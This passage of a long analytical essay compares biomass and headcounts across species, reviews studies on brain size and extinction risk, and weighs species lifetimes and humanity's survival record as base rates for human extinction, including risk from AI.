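Measuring growth since 1850 leaves out the earlier period when many of the largest land mammals died out. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the total mass of mammals has roughly quadrupled since before those extinctions, from about 0.04 gigatonnes of carbon to 0.17. They warn that the earlier figure is very hard to estimate. The land mammal part of it comes from a 2008 study by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky.

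Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, argue that Barnosky's figure is far too low. By their reading, he put the plant-eating mammals of the late Ice Age at about 200 million tonnes. Many plant-eaters produce methane when they digest food, and another team's data on methane in air bubbles trapped in old ice imply about 800 million tonnes.

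Manzano and colleagues also made their own estimate. They found that well-stocked grazing land, from the Serengeti to the former bison range of North America, typically supports about 10 tonnes of large plant-eaters per square kilometre. They applied this density to 62 million square kilometres of land that could have been open grazing country, and 1 tonne per square kilometre to another 71 million:

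(62 million × 10) + (71 million × 1) ≈ 690 million tonnes

The total mass of large plant-eaters today, most of it livestock, is estimated at 740 to 950 million tonnes. If Barnosky's starting figure of 200 million tonnes is right, the total has grown four- or fivefold. If the higher estimates are right, it has hardly changed, and people have mostly replaced wild animals with their own. The higher estimates also imply a greater loss of wild animals, because a fall from 700 million tonnes to today's 20 million is 97%, compared with 90% from 200 million.

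The 690 million figure is weakest in its estimate of density. Researchers tend to study animals where they are plentiful, so applying the densities measured there to a much larger area can greatly overestimate the total. The same problem came up in a dispute over the 2023 census, when critics used local densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species of wild mammal. In *Reply to Santini et al.*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this method would give Australia 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person. The methane estimate avoids this particular problem, so it is the stronger evidence for a high starting point.

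### Humans, cattle, ants, beetles and bacteria

The next table compares humans with four other groups on mass, headcount, number of species and age. Some of the entries are rough.

| Group | Mass (Gt carbon) | Individuals | Named species | Age of lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.06–0.07 | 8 billion | 1 | about 300,000 years |
| Cattle | 0.07 | about 1.4 billion | 1 | about 10,000 years since domestication |
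| Ants | 0.012 | 20 million billion | about 14,000 | over 100 million years |
| Beetles | probably under 0.06 | unknown | over 380,000 | about 297 million years |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 10^30 | about 10,000 | over 3 billion years |

The cattle headcount assumes an average weight of 300 kilograms. The ant figures come from a worldwide survey that Fayle and Klimes (2022) reviewed in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*. By its estimates, there are 2.5 million ants per person, and all ants together weigh a fifth as much as all humans. Fayle and Klimes think both numbers are probably too low because the survey undercounted ants in treetops. At one site in Borneo, researchers found 806 ants per square metre when they sampled every layer of the forest canopy, compared with 40 when they sampled from the ground.

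The species count for beetles comes from *Integrated phylogenomics and fossil data illuminate the evolution of beetles*, and their age comes from Zhang, Che and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary history of Coleoptera revealed by extensive sampling of genes and species*. The figure for their mass is an upper limit calculated from Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*. Excluding mites, springtails, termites and ants from the soil total, but keeping all arthropods that live above ground, leaves about 110 million tonnes of dry matter, or 0.055 gigatonnes of carbon. Beetles are only part of that total, so on the central estimates all the world's beetles weigh less than humans do, although the data on insects above ground are poor enough that this could be wrong.

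Among the groups in the table, humans do best by mass, roughly tying with cattle for second place, with about a thousandth of the mass of bacteria. They rank fourth by headcount and tie for last by number of species.

Bacteria come first on every measure except the number of named species, where beetles lead, probably because so few bacteria have been named. *Unbinned contigs expand known diversity in the global microbiome*, the source of the cell count for bacteria and archaea (another group of simple cells), gives estimates of between a million and a trillion species for the two groups together. Lennon and Locey (2020) defend the upper end in *More support for Earth's massive microbiome*. Wiens thinks most species on Earth are probably bacteria that live with insects and other animals. If so, the great variety of beetles is one reason there are even more species of bacteria.

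The table compares groups of different taxonomic ranks. Humans are a species, ants are a family and beetles are an order. Humans belong to the primates, an order with about 500 species, far fewer than beetles. According to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals* (2025), wild primates account for 4% of wild land mammal mass, or about 0.8 million tonnes. Humans have a combined mass of about 400 million tonnes. Primates are therefore a very successful order by mass, but humans make up about 99.8% of that mass.

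Humans also look less dominant by headcount among the mammals, the group in which they look most dominant by weight. A discussion of the 2023 census data, also called *The global biomass of wild mammals*, gives about 56 billion bats and 26 billion rodents. Bats alone outnumber people seven to one. But there are roughly 1,400 species of bat, averaging about 40 million individuals each, so humans outnumber the average bat species 200 to 1.

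The claim that humans are the most successful species therefore fails on most of these measures. One can defend the weaker claim that humans are among the heaviest animal species by total mass and are unusually numerous for a large mammal. But how much humans have changed everything else explains better than either fact why people think of them as dominant. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants is about half what it was before civilization. That implies a loss of around 450 gigatonnes of carbon, more than 7,000 times the carbon in all the people alive today.

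### Cattle and the meaning of prosperity

Cattle have done about as well as humans by weight. The Weizmann Institute of Science puts them at 420 million tonnes, slightly above the 390 million for humans in the 2023 census and about equal to the newer human figure. The total mass of cattle has quadrupled since 1850. Cattle are among the most successful mammals by biomass alone, but people decide which cattle breed, where they live, what they eat and when they die. People have also shaped the traits of cattle through generations of selective breeding.

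An often repeated figure is that humans and livestock make up about 95% of mammal mass. Most of that is livestock. Adding livestock to the human total makes sense as a rough measure of what humans control, since people own the animals, but the combined figure doesn't measure how well each species is doing.

Cattle show that abundance is different from autonomy (the ability to direct one's own life) and from welfare (how well a life goes for the one living it). A herd on good pasture can weigh the same as a herd in a crowded feedlot, so biomass alone can't distinguish them. Doubling the number of animals in the feedlot would double the biomass there and might also double the total suffering.

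An animal can also have good welfare but little autonomy. Dogs, including strays, weigh about as much in total as all wild land mammals combined. A well-kept pet may eat better and live longer than a wolf, but its owner decides whether it ever goes outside or has puppies. The wolf clearly has more autonomy, but it may starve, so it isn't obvious which of them is better off.

A prediction that humans will prosper alongside more capable AI is a claim about welfare, and usually about autonomy too. Population figures can't establish either. Ten billion people could live in a future where AI systems make every important decision, and their lives could be pleasant or miserable. A smaller population wouldn't necessarily mean that people were worse off, since many populations are shrinking because people choose to have fewer children. The claim that humans will merely survive is much weaker, and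 cattle are some evidence that a less capable species can survive, in enormous numbers, under the control of a more capable one.

How much autonomy a group needs to prosper depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and suffering matter, people could in principle prosper as well-treated pets. Many people would reject that because they think running their own affairs is part of a good life. Autonomy has practical value on either view, because without it a group's welfare depends on what those in charge want. Cattle are numerous because people want beef, milk and leather, and if demand collapsed, farmers would stop breeding most of them. Anyone who finds the success of cattle reassuring about AI would need to explain what an AI would want from humans, why it would keep wanting it, and why getting it would require treating humans well.

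## Do animals with larger brains survive better?

Humans are both intelligent and numerous, but a single species can't show that one caused the other. A better test is to compare survival across many species with different brain sizes. Biologists have looked for an effect of brain size in extinct mammals, endangered mammals, prehistoric birds and animals that people released in new places. Some found that larger brains protect a species, some found that they put it at risk, and some found no effect.

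### Mammals that outlived the Ice Age

In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (2022), Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when many large mammals disappeared. Brains don't fossilise, so they used braincase volume instead. They left out animals under 1.4 kilograms and those living only on small islands, where isolation can affect both brain size and extinction risk.

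On average, the survivors had braincases 83% larger than extinct mammals of the same body size. Much of this gap comes from a few groups that lost nearly all their large members. Giant ground sloths and the one-tonne marsupial *Diprotodon*, for example, belonged to orders whose members have small brains for their size. The largest extinct animal in the sloths' order weighed about 4.6 tonnes, while the largest survivor in the sample is a 24-kilogram anteater. The gap fell to 53% when the researchers gave each order its own baseline, and to 14% when they took the whole family tree into account.

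The 14% figure is the safest of the three, because related species share much more than brain size, often including a continent. Many of the giant species with small brains lived in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. None of the models includes continent as a factor, so the link between brain size and survival may partly reflect where the animals lived.

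Dembitzer and colleagues also modelled which species went extinct. Leaving out a term for shared ancestry, their main equation is

log-odds of extinction = constant + 10.49 × log₁₀(body mass) − 10.73 × log₁₀(braincase volume)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of extinction divided by the chance of survival. Among animals of equal body mass, a 10% larger braincase is associated with about 36% lower odds of extinction. Changing the brain coefficient by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 27% to 43%. Body mass mattered more than brain size. A model with only body mass and ancestry explained 81% of the variation, and adding brain size raised this to 84%, though a standard test that penalises extra complexity still clearly favoured including it.

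The survivors' brains had not been evolving faster than those of the extinct species. This suggests that their brains were already large when the crisis came and had evolved for other reasons.

### Large in absolute terms, or large for the body

An elephant's brain is far heavier than a mouse's, mainly because its body is far heavier. In *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) estimated that brain mass in mammals rises roughly with the two-thirds power of body mass. A mammal ten times as heavy as another therefore usually has a brain about 4.6 times as heavy. A species' relative brain size is how far its brain mass is above or below what is expected for its body mass.

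"Large-brained species" can therefore mean two different reference classes, and they can have opposite base rates. The species in this example are invented:

| Invented group | Species | Extinct | Share extinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large body, small brain for its size | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| Large body, large brain for its size | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Small body, small brain for its size | 50 | 5 | 10% |
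| Small body, large brain for its size | 50 | 2.5 on average | 5% |

Within each body size, the species with relatively larger brains die out less often. But suppose every large-bodied species has a heavier brain than every small-bodied one, as elephants do compared with mice. When the 200 species are sorted by absolute brain mass, 50% of the heavy-brained half died out, compared with 7.5% of the light-brained half. Heavier brains appear to increase extinction risk because the species that have them also have larger bodies.

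Even a comparison of relative brain size can mislead if it ignores body size. Suppose that 80 of the 100 large-bodied species have relatively large brains, but only 20 of the 100 small-bodied species do. With the same four extinction rates, 33% of the relatively large-brained species die out (32 large-bodied and 1 small-bodied), compared with 20% of the relatively small-brained ones. Relatively large brains still lower the extinction rate at each body size, even though relatively large-brained species die out more often overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

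The equation for real mammals contains the same conflict. If one animal is ten times as heavy as another and has the usual brain for its size, the body term adds 10.49 to the log-odds of extinction and the larger brain subtracts about 7.2. The net increase of about 3.3 multiplies the odds of extinction by 28. So the species with the heaviest brains were generally the most likely to die out, even though a heavier brain was associated with survival among animals of the same body weight.

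Which reference class to use depends on the question. The 50% and 7.5% figures are right for predicting a species' fate when only its absolute brain mass is known. A test of whether a larger brain helps survival should compare animals of the same body size, because body size affects both brain size and extinction risk.

### Animals released in new places

Mammals that people release outside their native range offer a more direct test of whether brains help with unfamiliar problems. Sol and colleagues collected more than 400 such releases, covering 66 species with known brain sizes. About 77% produced a lasting population. Relative brain size predicted which releases would succeed, even after the researchers allowed for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species used, but absolute brain mass didn't.

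People chose which animals to release and where, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Its advantage over the study of extinct mammals is that different species faced the same kind of challenge in many regions. But a population that has lasted a few decades in a new country may not last a million years, so the study is better evidence about colonising than about persistence.

Results for other animals are mixed. *Smart Moves*, a study of introduced amphibians and reptiles, found that relatively large-brained species succeeded more often in six of seven regions but less often in the seventh, Australasia. It suggests this is because food is scarce there and brains use a lot of energy. *Brain size not important for invasive species*, an article in Practical Fishkeeping, covers a study of 39 introduced fish species in which fecundity and parental care predicted success but brain size didn't.

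### Why endangered mammals show the opposite

In *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016), the biologist Eric Abelson found that living mammal species with larger brains relative to their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if they were small-bodied.

Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, found a likely reason why larger-brained mammals are at greater risk. They scored 474 living species from 0 to 4 by their categories on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species. They then compared 36 diagrams of how traits might affect one another and the risk of extinction. In the one that fitted the data best, larger brains lead to longer pregnancies and later weaning, both of which raise the risk of extinction.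 Diagrams that left out the link between brains and reproduction fitted much worse. Species that breed slowly take longer to replace animals that hunters kill. The same pattern appeared among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit.

After allowing for slow reproduction, the researchers found no benefit or harm from brain size across the whole sample. Among the 94 primates, though, larger brains still went with greater danger. *phylopath*, a paper introducing software for this kind of analysis, reran the test on their data and reached the same overall conclusion. This confirms the calculation but adds no new animals.

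An experiment supports the idea that larger brains reduce the number of offspring. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues recount that guppies other researchers had bred for large brains produced 19% fewer young than guppies bred for small ones. Large brains may also limit how many animals an area can feed. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* compares two primates that each weigh 11 kilograms and eat similar food. The Barbary macaque has a 95-gram brain and lives at a density of 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang, a gibbon, has a 123-gram brain and lives at a density of 14.

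*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026) examined 314 species and also found that larger brains predicted higher risk from several threats, including hunting, farming and climate change. Asanbe planned to drop combinations of traits that were too closely correlated, but the overall model includes both brain mass and body mass, which are so closely correlated that their separate effects are hard to estimate.

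Both main studies allow for body size, so the difference between absolute and relative brain size can't explain why these results conflict with those of Dembitzer and colleagues. The treatment of slow reproduction doesn't explain the conflict either. Slow reproduction partly results from having a large brain, so a fair estimate of the brain's overall effect has to include its effect through slow reproduction. Dembitzer and colleagues did not adjust for slow reproduction and still found that larger brains were associated with survival.

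One likely reason is that the studies include different species. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues looked only at living mammals, which had survived earlier extinctions. If small-brained slow breeders mostly died out long ago, the slow breeders still alive would tend to have large brains, and large brains would seem to raise extinction risk more than they do. Abelson suggested a similar effect in the Americas, where many of the species lost earlier were large-bodied. Business Recorder reports this idea under the name "endangerment filtering". The studies also measure different outcomes, since a species on the Red List may recover rather than go extinct.

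The threats to animals may also have changed. In a later study of fossil carnivores, described in UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, Abelson found that over the past 40 million years a doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction, except in the largest 10% of species. Abelson thinks humans reversed this effect. ScienceAlert quotes the argument that thinking can't save animals when people bulldoze their forest.

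This explanation is plausible, but the evidence on which threats intelligence helps with is inconsistent. Researchers including Daniel Sol, who led the work on introduced mammals, used more than 3,800 records of birds trying new foods or new ways of feeding. McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* reports that the inventive species coped better with habitat loss, for which Abelson saw no cognitive solution, but that inventiveness didn't help against overhunting. Dembitzer and colleagues, however, suggest that large brains may have helped Ice Age mammals respond to human hunters. These claims could each be true of different animals, but nobody has shown that a single rule about threats covers them all.

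The link between large brains and endangerment also varies with body size. Abelson found it was strongest among small mammals. *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* found that vulnerable marsupials had larger brains than other marsupials if they were large-bodied, but smaller brains if they were small-bodied.

### Prehistoric birds

Birds are a useful comparison because Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suspected that birds can avoid some of the reproductive disadvantages of larger brains. In many bird species, the mother has help feeding the young, so a larger brain need not mean fewer offspring. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, a study of 220 species, found lower adult mortality in species with larger brains. Lower mortality means that individual adults live longer, but their species can still shrink if they have too few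 young.

The largest test on extinct birds found no effect of brain size. Lemoine, Sayol and Faurby (2026), in *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands*, compared 426 species that died out before 1500 with more than 10,000 others. Heavy birds and scavengers were more likely to go extinct, as were birds in places that had lost many of their large animals. They estimated that a typical island bird weighing 100 grams had a 13% chance of extinction, compared with 89% for one weighing 10 kilograms. Relative brain size was not in the best model for either islands or continents, and when the researchers added it, its estimated effect was close to zero.

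This is weaker evidence against an effect than the sample size suggests. Lemoine and colleagues had brain measurements for only about 4% of the extinct birds, or around 17 species. For the rest, they used the value from the closest relative with data. If that relative is still alive, the analysis gives both birds the same relative brain size, which hides any real difference between them. In mammals, the gap that remained after allowing for ancestry was only 14%, and this method would miss a gap of that size between close relatives. The study does show that body mass had a large effect on bird extinctions. It did not detect an effect of brain size, but one may still exist.

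### Brain size as a stand-in for intelligence

None of these extinction studies tested the intelligence of the animals that died out. They all rely on brain size, and which animals count as intelligent depends on how it is measured. *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals* compared three measures. Mammals with high absolute brain mass tend to have long, infrequent pregnancies and long lives, while those with a high ratio of brain to body mass tend to have short, frequent pregnancies and short lives. Mammals with a high encephalization quotient, which is actual brain size divided by the size expected for the body, tend to mature late and have small litters. Slow breeders therefore tend to rank higher by absolute mass than by the simple ratio, and since slow breeding is itself a risk factor for extinction, the choice of measure can determine whether intelligence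 seems to help animals survive.

Some evidence links relative brain size to useful abilities. In *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size*, Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009) linked it in birds to how often observers had recorded new feeding behaviour, especially new techniques. However, Sol and colleagues cite a study of non-human primates in which overall brain size predicted cognitive ability better than the encephalization quotient did. If that holds in other animals, the brain measure that best predicts survival may not be the best measure of intelligence.

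Relative brain size can also increase when a lineage evolves smaller bodies but keeps brains of the same size, although its members may be no better at solving problems. Sol and colleagues add that whole-brain size can't show which parts of the brain matter, though they argue that coping with a new environment uses many parts at once.

Relative brain size is probably a good enough proxy for intelligence to show that the behavioural flexibility of larger-brained animals sometimes helps them in unfamiliar conditions. It is too rough to show how much added intelligence lowers the risk of extinction. There is no agreed unit for converting brain size into intelligence, and a 10% larger braincase doesn't mean 10% more intelligence.

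### Beyond the range of the data

Mammal brains range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to about 9.2 kilograms in the sperm whale, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The human brain, at about 1.4 kilograms, is well within this range, but humans have abilities far beyond those of any other mammal. Humans are therefore a test case for extending a trend in brain size to a much more capable mind.

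The trend among primates fails this test badly. Larger-brained primates are more endangered, partly because they breed slowly and partly for reasons the path analysis couldn't identify. Extended to a primate with a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, that trend would predict a rare animal at high risk of extinction, but there are 8 billion humans. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note this contrast. Humans have the same kinds of disadvantage, including long childhoods, but they also grow food, treat diseases and pass on what they learn on a far larger scale than any other primate.

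A trend among animals is even less reliable as a guide to AI, because it combines the benefits of intelligence with the drawbacks of growing a brain from food inside a mother. An AI system has no gestation or weaning, and its developers can copy it as soon as they have trained it, so the main harm that Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found has no obvious counterpart in AI. The benefit may not apply to AI either, because Dembitzer and colleagues measured it in animals that had to find their own food and avoid predators, while people supply an AI system with electricity and hardware.

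The animal data may be more informative about the less capable side. Most of the mammals in these studies were coping with humans, who are far more intelligent than any of them. Under that pressure, body size and speed of reproduction often mattered more for survival than being somewhat cleverer than related species. Some of the cleverest mammals, such as the great apes, are now among the most endangered.

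## Species lifetimes as a base rate for human extinction

Comparing brain sizes shows which animals are more likely to die out, but not how often species die out overall. Some papers on AI risk begin with a figure that seems to give this rate. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) opens with the estimate that over 99% of the species that have lived on Earth are extinct. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of safety research, gives the same figure and urges humanity to study threats to its survival "to avoid a similar fate".

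The figure has no time span in it, so it isn't a rate. More than 90% of all the people ever born are dead, but that doesn't tell a healthy thirty-year-old the chance of dying this year. If the number of living species stays steady, the share of all species that have gone extinct after a history of T years is

T ÷ (T + L)

where L is the average lifetime of a species. Animals have existed for about 600 million years. If their species last 5 million years on average, 99.2% of them are now extinct. If they last 100,000 years, the average Mayr assumed, it is 99.98%. Both figures are "over 99%", but the risk per century is fifty times higher in the second case.

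The share also includes species that gradually changed into new ones. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that we might not want to count these cases as catastrophes.

### Yearly and per-century risks

If a species faces the same extinction risk every year, that risk is one divided by the average lifetime in years, and the risk per century is about a hundred times as much. Biologists usually give the background extinction rate in extinctions per million species-years. A rate of 1 means that, on average, one species in a million dies out each year.

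Most of the lifetimes in the table are estimates by the palaeontologist David Raup, reprinted in *Q&A*, an article on extinctions and the impact of *Homo sapiens*. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* gives the plant rate. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives the figures for *Homo* and for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives).

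| Reference class | Lifetime or rate | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fossil groups | 0.5–5 million years | 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000 |
| Invertebrates | 11 million years | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 110,000 |
| Plants | 0.05–0.35 per million species-years | 1 in 3 million to 1 in 20 million | 1 in 29,000 to 1 in 200,000 |
| Mammals | 1 million years | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
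| Hominins | median of 620,000–970,000 years | 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* | 700,000 and 1.7 million years | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 17,000 |
| Widespread species | longer than average, no agreed figure | lower than for similar species | lower than for similar species |

(The hominin lifetimes are medians. With a constant risk, the median is only 69% of the average, so the calculation allows for that.)

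Mammals are the obvious reference class for humans, but published rates for them range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or between a 1 in 435,000 and a 1 in 5,600 chance of extinction per species per century. The lowest rate comes from family trees based on DNA, a method that other researchers have criticised. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) still concludes from several kinds of evidence that the usual benchmark of 1 is too high. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a rate of 2. A high background rate is a cautious choice for that paper's purpose because it makes modern extinctions look less exceptional, but it also raises the estimated risk to humans.

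Palaeontologists can often identify only the genus of a fossil, and a genus lasts until its last species dies out. Extinction rates for genera therefore understate rates for species, as *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* explains. Rates can also look much faster when researchers measure them over shorter periods, according to *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*. Extinctions come in pulses, so an average over millions of years is probably too high for most centuries and far too low for a few.

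Humans also differ from a typical mammal in ways that should affect our extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention our large range, large population and varied diet, which tend to protect a species, although our large bodies and long generations may increase the risk. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in all the environments where people live. However, *Homo erectus* died out despite living across much of Africa and Asia. Nobody seems to have a good extinction rate for species as widespread as ours. If such species lasted ten times as long as the average mammal species, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 per century, but the factor of ten is only an illustration.

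### What 200,000 years of survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided choosing among other species by using the survival of humans themselves. Suppose the risk of extinction is r every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − r, and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r) multiplied by itself t times. For a small r, that is almost exactly

e^(−rt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. To find the yearly risk at which the chance of surviving that long would have been only p, we solve for r:

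r = ln(1 ÷ p) ÷ t

If the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years was one in a million, the yearly extinction risk was ln(1,000,000) divided by 200,000, which is 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000. If the chance was one in ten, the yearly risk was roughly 1 in 87,000. Starting the count earlier lowers these limits.

| Record of survival | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
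|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

If the risk of extinction had been as high as 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving would have been one in a million. The probability that the risk was that high also depends on what someone believed beforehand. A person who started out treating all rates as equally likely would put the probability of a risk above 1 in 14,000 at exactly one in a million, while someone with a strong prior reason to expect a high risk would put it higher.

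The true risk could also be anywhere below these limits, which are easy to mistake for estimates. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is 1 in 870 per century, more than ten times the usual figure for mammals. Using the genus brings the limit close to the mammal rate, but several species of *Homo* died out in those 2 million years while the genus survived, so its record doesn't show how safe any one species was.

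Mandel cites the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who used our species' age differently and estimated with 95% confidence that the species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. Gott's method assumes that we are observing the species at a random moment in its existence. The chance that it ends within the next Y years is then Y divided by the sum of Y and its present age. For the next century that is about 1 in 2,000, five times the mammal figure. But the method uses only our species' age, although we know much more about humans and other mammals.

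### Testing for a lucky record

Every living creature has an unbroken line of ancestors going back more than 3 billion years. Putting 3.5 billion years into the formula would put the yearly risk of extinction below about 1 in 1.5 billion, which is far too low for a species. The formula fails here because a creature whose ancestors had died out would not exist. The same observation selection effect could distort the 200,000-year record if only a species that had survived for a long time could produce people who study its past.

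To test this, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a step to the model. After *Homo sapiens* appears, it has to develop something, perhaps language or science, before anyone can investigate how long the species has survived. They then considered only the histories in which humans reach that step before going extinct.

In their simplest version, the step has the same chance of happening every year. The bias is worst when that chance is tiny, and in that limit the likelihood of our record becomes

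e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

For a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the extra factor makes our survival about 15 times as likely as before. This raises the one-in-a-million limit only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the one-in-ten limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. The shift is small because a high risk would leave most observers with a short record. For example, if the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 and a step normally took a million years, the few populations that completed the step would typically do so after about 1,000 years.

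Another version lets the chance of the step rise over time, and a third requires several steps in a row. In both, the bias stays small unless observers almost never appear early. In the version with several steps, it takes about 16 steps for the expected record of a population facing the 1 in 14,000 risk to reach around 200,000 years. The chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion.

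Only the last version could defeat the argument. If observers always take a fixed time to appear, and that time is about 200,000 years, the record contains no information about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because almost every biological and cultural process involves chance. They imagine a world where the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and humans need exactly 200,000 years to appear. They put the chance of surviving that long at 1 in 200 million, though e^(−20) is closer to 1 in 500 million. They argue that anyone who accepts such luck in survival should also accept that observers could have appeared early by luck.

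They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This is only moderate support, because early art doesn't show that anyone could have dated fossils that early. If science needs farming, and farming needs a warm, steady climate like that of the past 12,000 years, observers could hardly have appeared during the Ice Age. But there was an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago, so even on that assumption the timing wasn't completely fixed.

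Evidence that doesn't depend on our own survival is more convincing. The extinction rates for mammals and hominins are all below the upper limits from humanity's 200,000-year record. So are the frequencies of the natural disasters most likely to kill everyone. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit about once every 6 million years, and vast lava floods happen every 20 to 30 million years. Large volcanic eruptions may happen every 17,000 years, but the worst of the past 2 million years, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, doesn't seem to have caused a population crash in most other great apes. If humans had survived Toba only by luck, we would expect more damage to those species.

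### Steinhardt's two classes

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, combines species extinctions with disasters in human history. Steinhardt took the disasters from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 85 that killed at least 0.1% of the world's population, and 17 that killed at least 1% in under a decade. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, which gives his rate of 2% a year.

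Steinhardt got his rate of 0.2% a year for disasters that kill 10% of people differently, by fitting a curve on which disasters ten times as deadly are ten times as rare. That rate implies a 5% chance of such a disaster in the next 25 years. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same post, lists all 17 disasters. Only the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%) passed 10%, and the worst since 1500 was the Second World War, at 3.1%. Counting the two plagues directly, over the roughly 2,250 years the list covers, gives about a 2% chance in 25 years.

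Steinhardt doesn't extend the curve to extinction. Doing so would imply that disasters that kill everyone come once every 5,000 years, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years at that rate is e^(−40), which is less than one in a hundred million billion. The curve must therefore fall faster somewhere beyond the data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* builds on earlier work that fitted 111 types of curve to deaths in past wars and found astronomically low odds of extinction. We can't determine from the historical record which curve is right that far beyond the data.

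Steinhardt uses a rate of about one extinction per million species-years, rising to between 2 and 10 times that during pulses. He contrasts this with the period from 50,000 to 10,000 years ago, when he says around 34% of all mammals died out instead of the expected 4%. But the 34% comes from a table in his draft that covers only species weighing 10 kilograms or more. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal extinctions in the past 126,000 years, compared with about 5,700 species alive today. That is about 6% of the combined total, half the 12% that one extinction per million species-years predicts. Either many small mammals died out without leaving identified fossils, or, as De Vos and colleagues argue, the predicted rate is too high.

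### From natural risk to AI

The total risk of extinction is roughly the natural risk plus the risk from new causes. AI more capable than humans didn't exist during the 200,000 years humans have survived, so that survival is evidence about the natural risk but not about the risk from AI. If the natural risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, someone who puts the risk from AI this century at 10% should put the total at about 10.01%, and someone who puts it at zero should put the total at 0.01%.

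The same goes for the 99% figure. At the mammal extinction rate, the "similar fate" that humanity should avoid is typically about a million years away. The claim that AI makes the matter urgent needs a separate argument.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen, and they name artificial general intelligence among the technologies we shouldn't dismiss. They use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate how quickly a new cause could dominate the risk of extinction. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If only 1 nuclear war in 1,000 would end in extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious limit.

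New conditions can also worsen old risks. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the survival limit ignores how natural threats interact with the weak points of modern civilization. The record is still of some use in such cases. Someone who claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year would need to explain how modern conditions have made it at least 14 times, and perhaps 870 times, as dangerous as the record allows.

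Applying the historical record to AI requires some form of the transfer assumption, and Steinhardt offers one. Many new technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe of the kind he counts, which he takes as a reason for a lower estimate. But AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate in large groups, as he finds epidemics, invasive species and human conquerors also do. He expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% he derives from historical data for the next 25 years. The 10 points are his own judgement about how much the shared features matter.

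*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) supplies a different premise, that general intelligence tends to create threats to the species that has it, and that AI may repeat the pattern faster. The paper's only example of a species with general intelligence is humans, who are still alive. Nuclear weapons are good evidence that such threats are possible, but not that the threats usually end in extinction.

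### Is there any suitable class?

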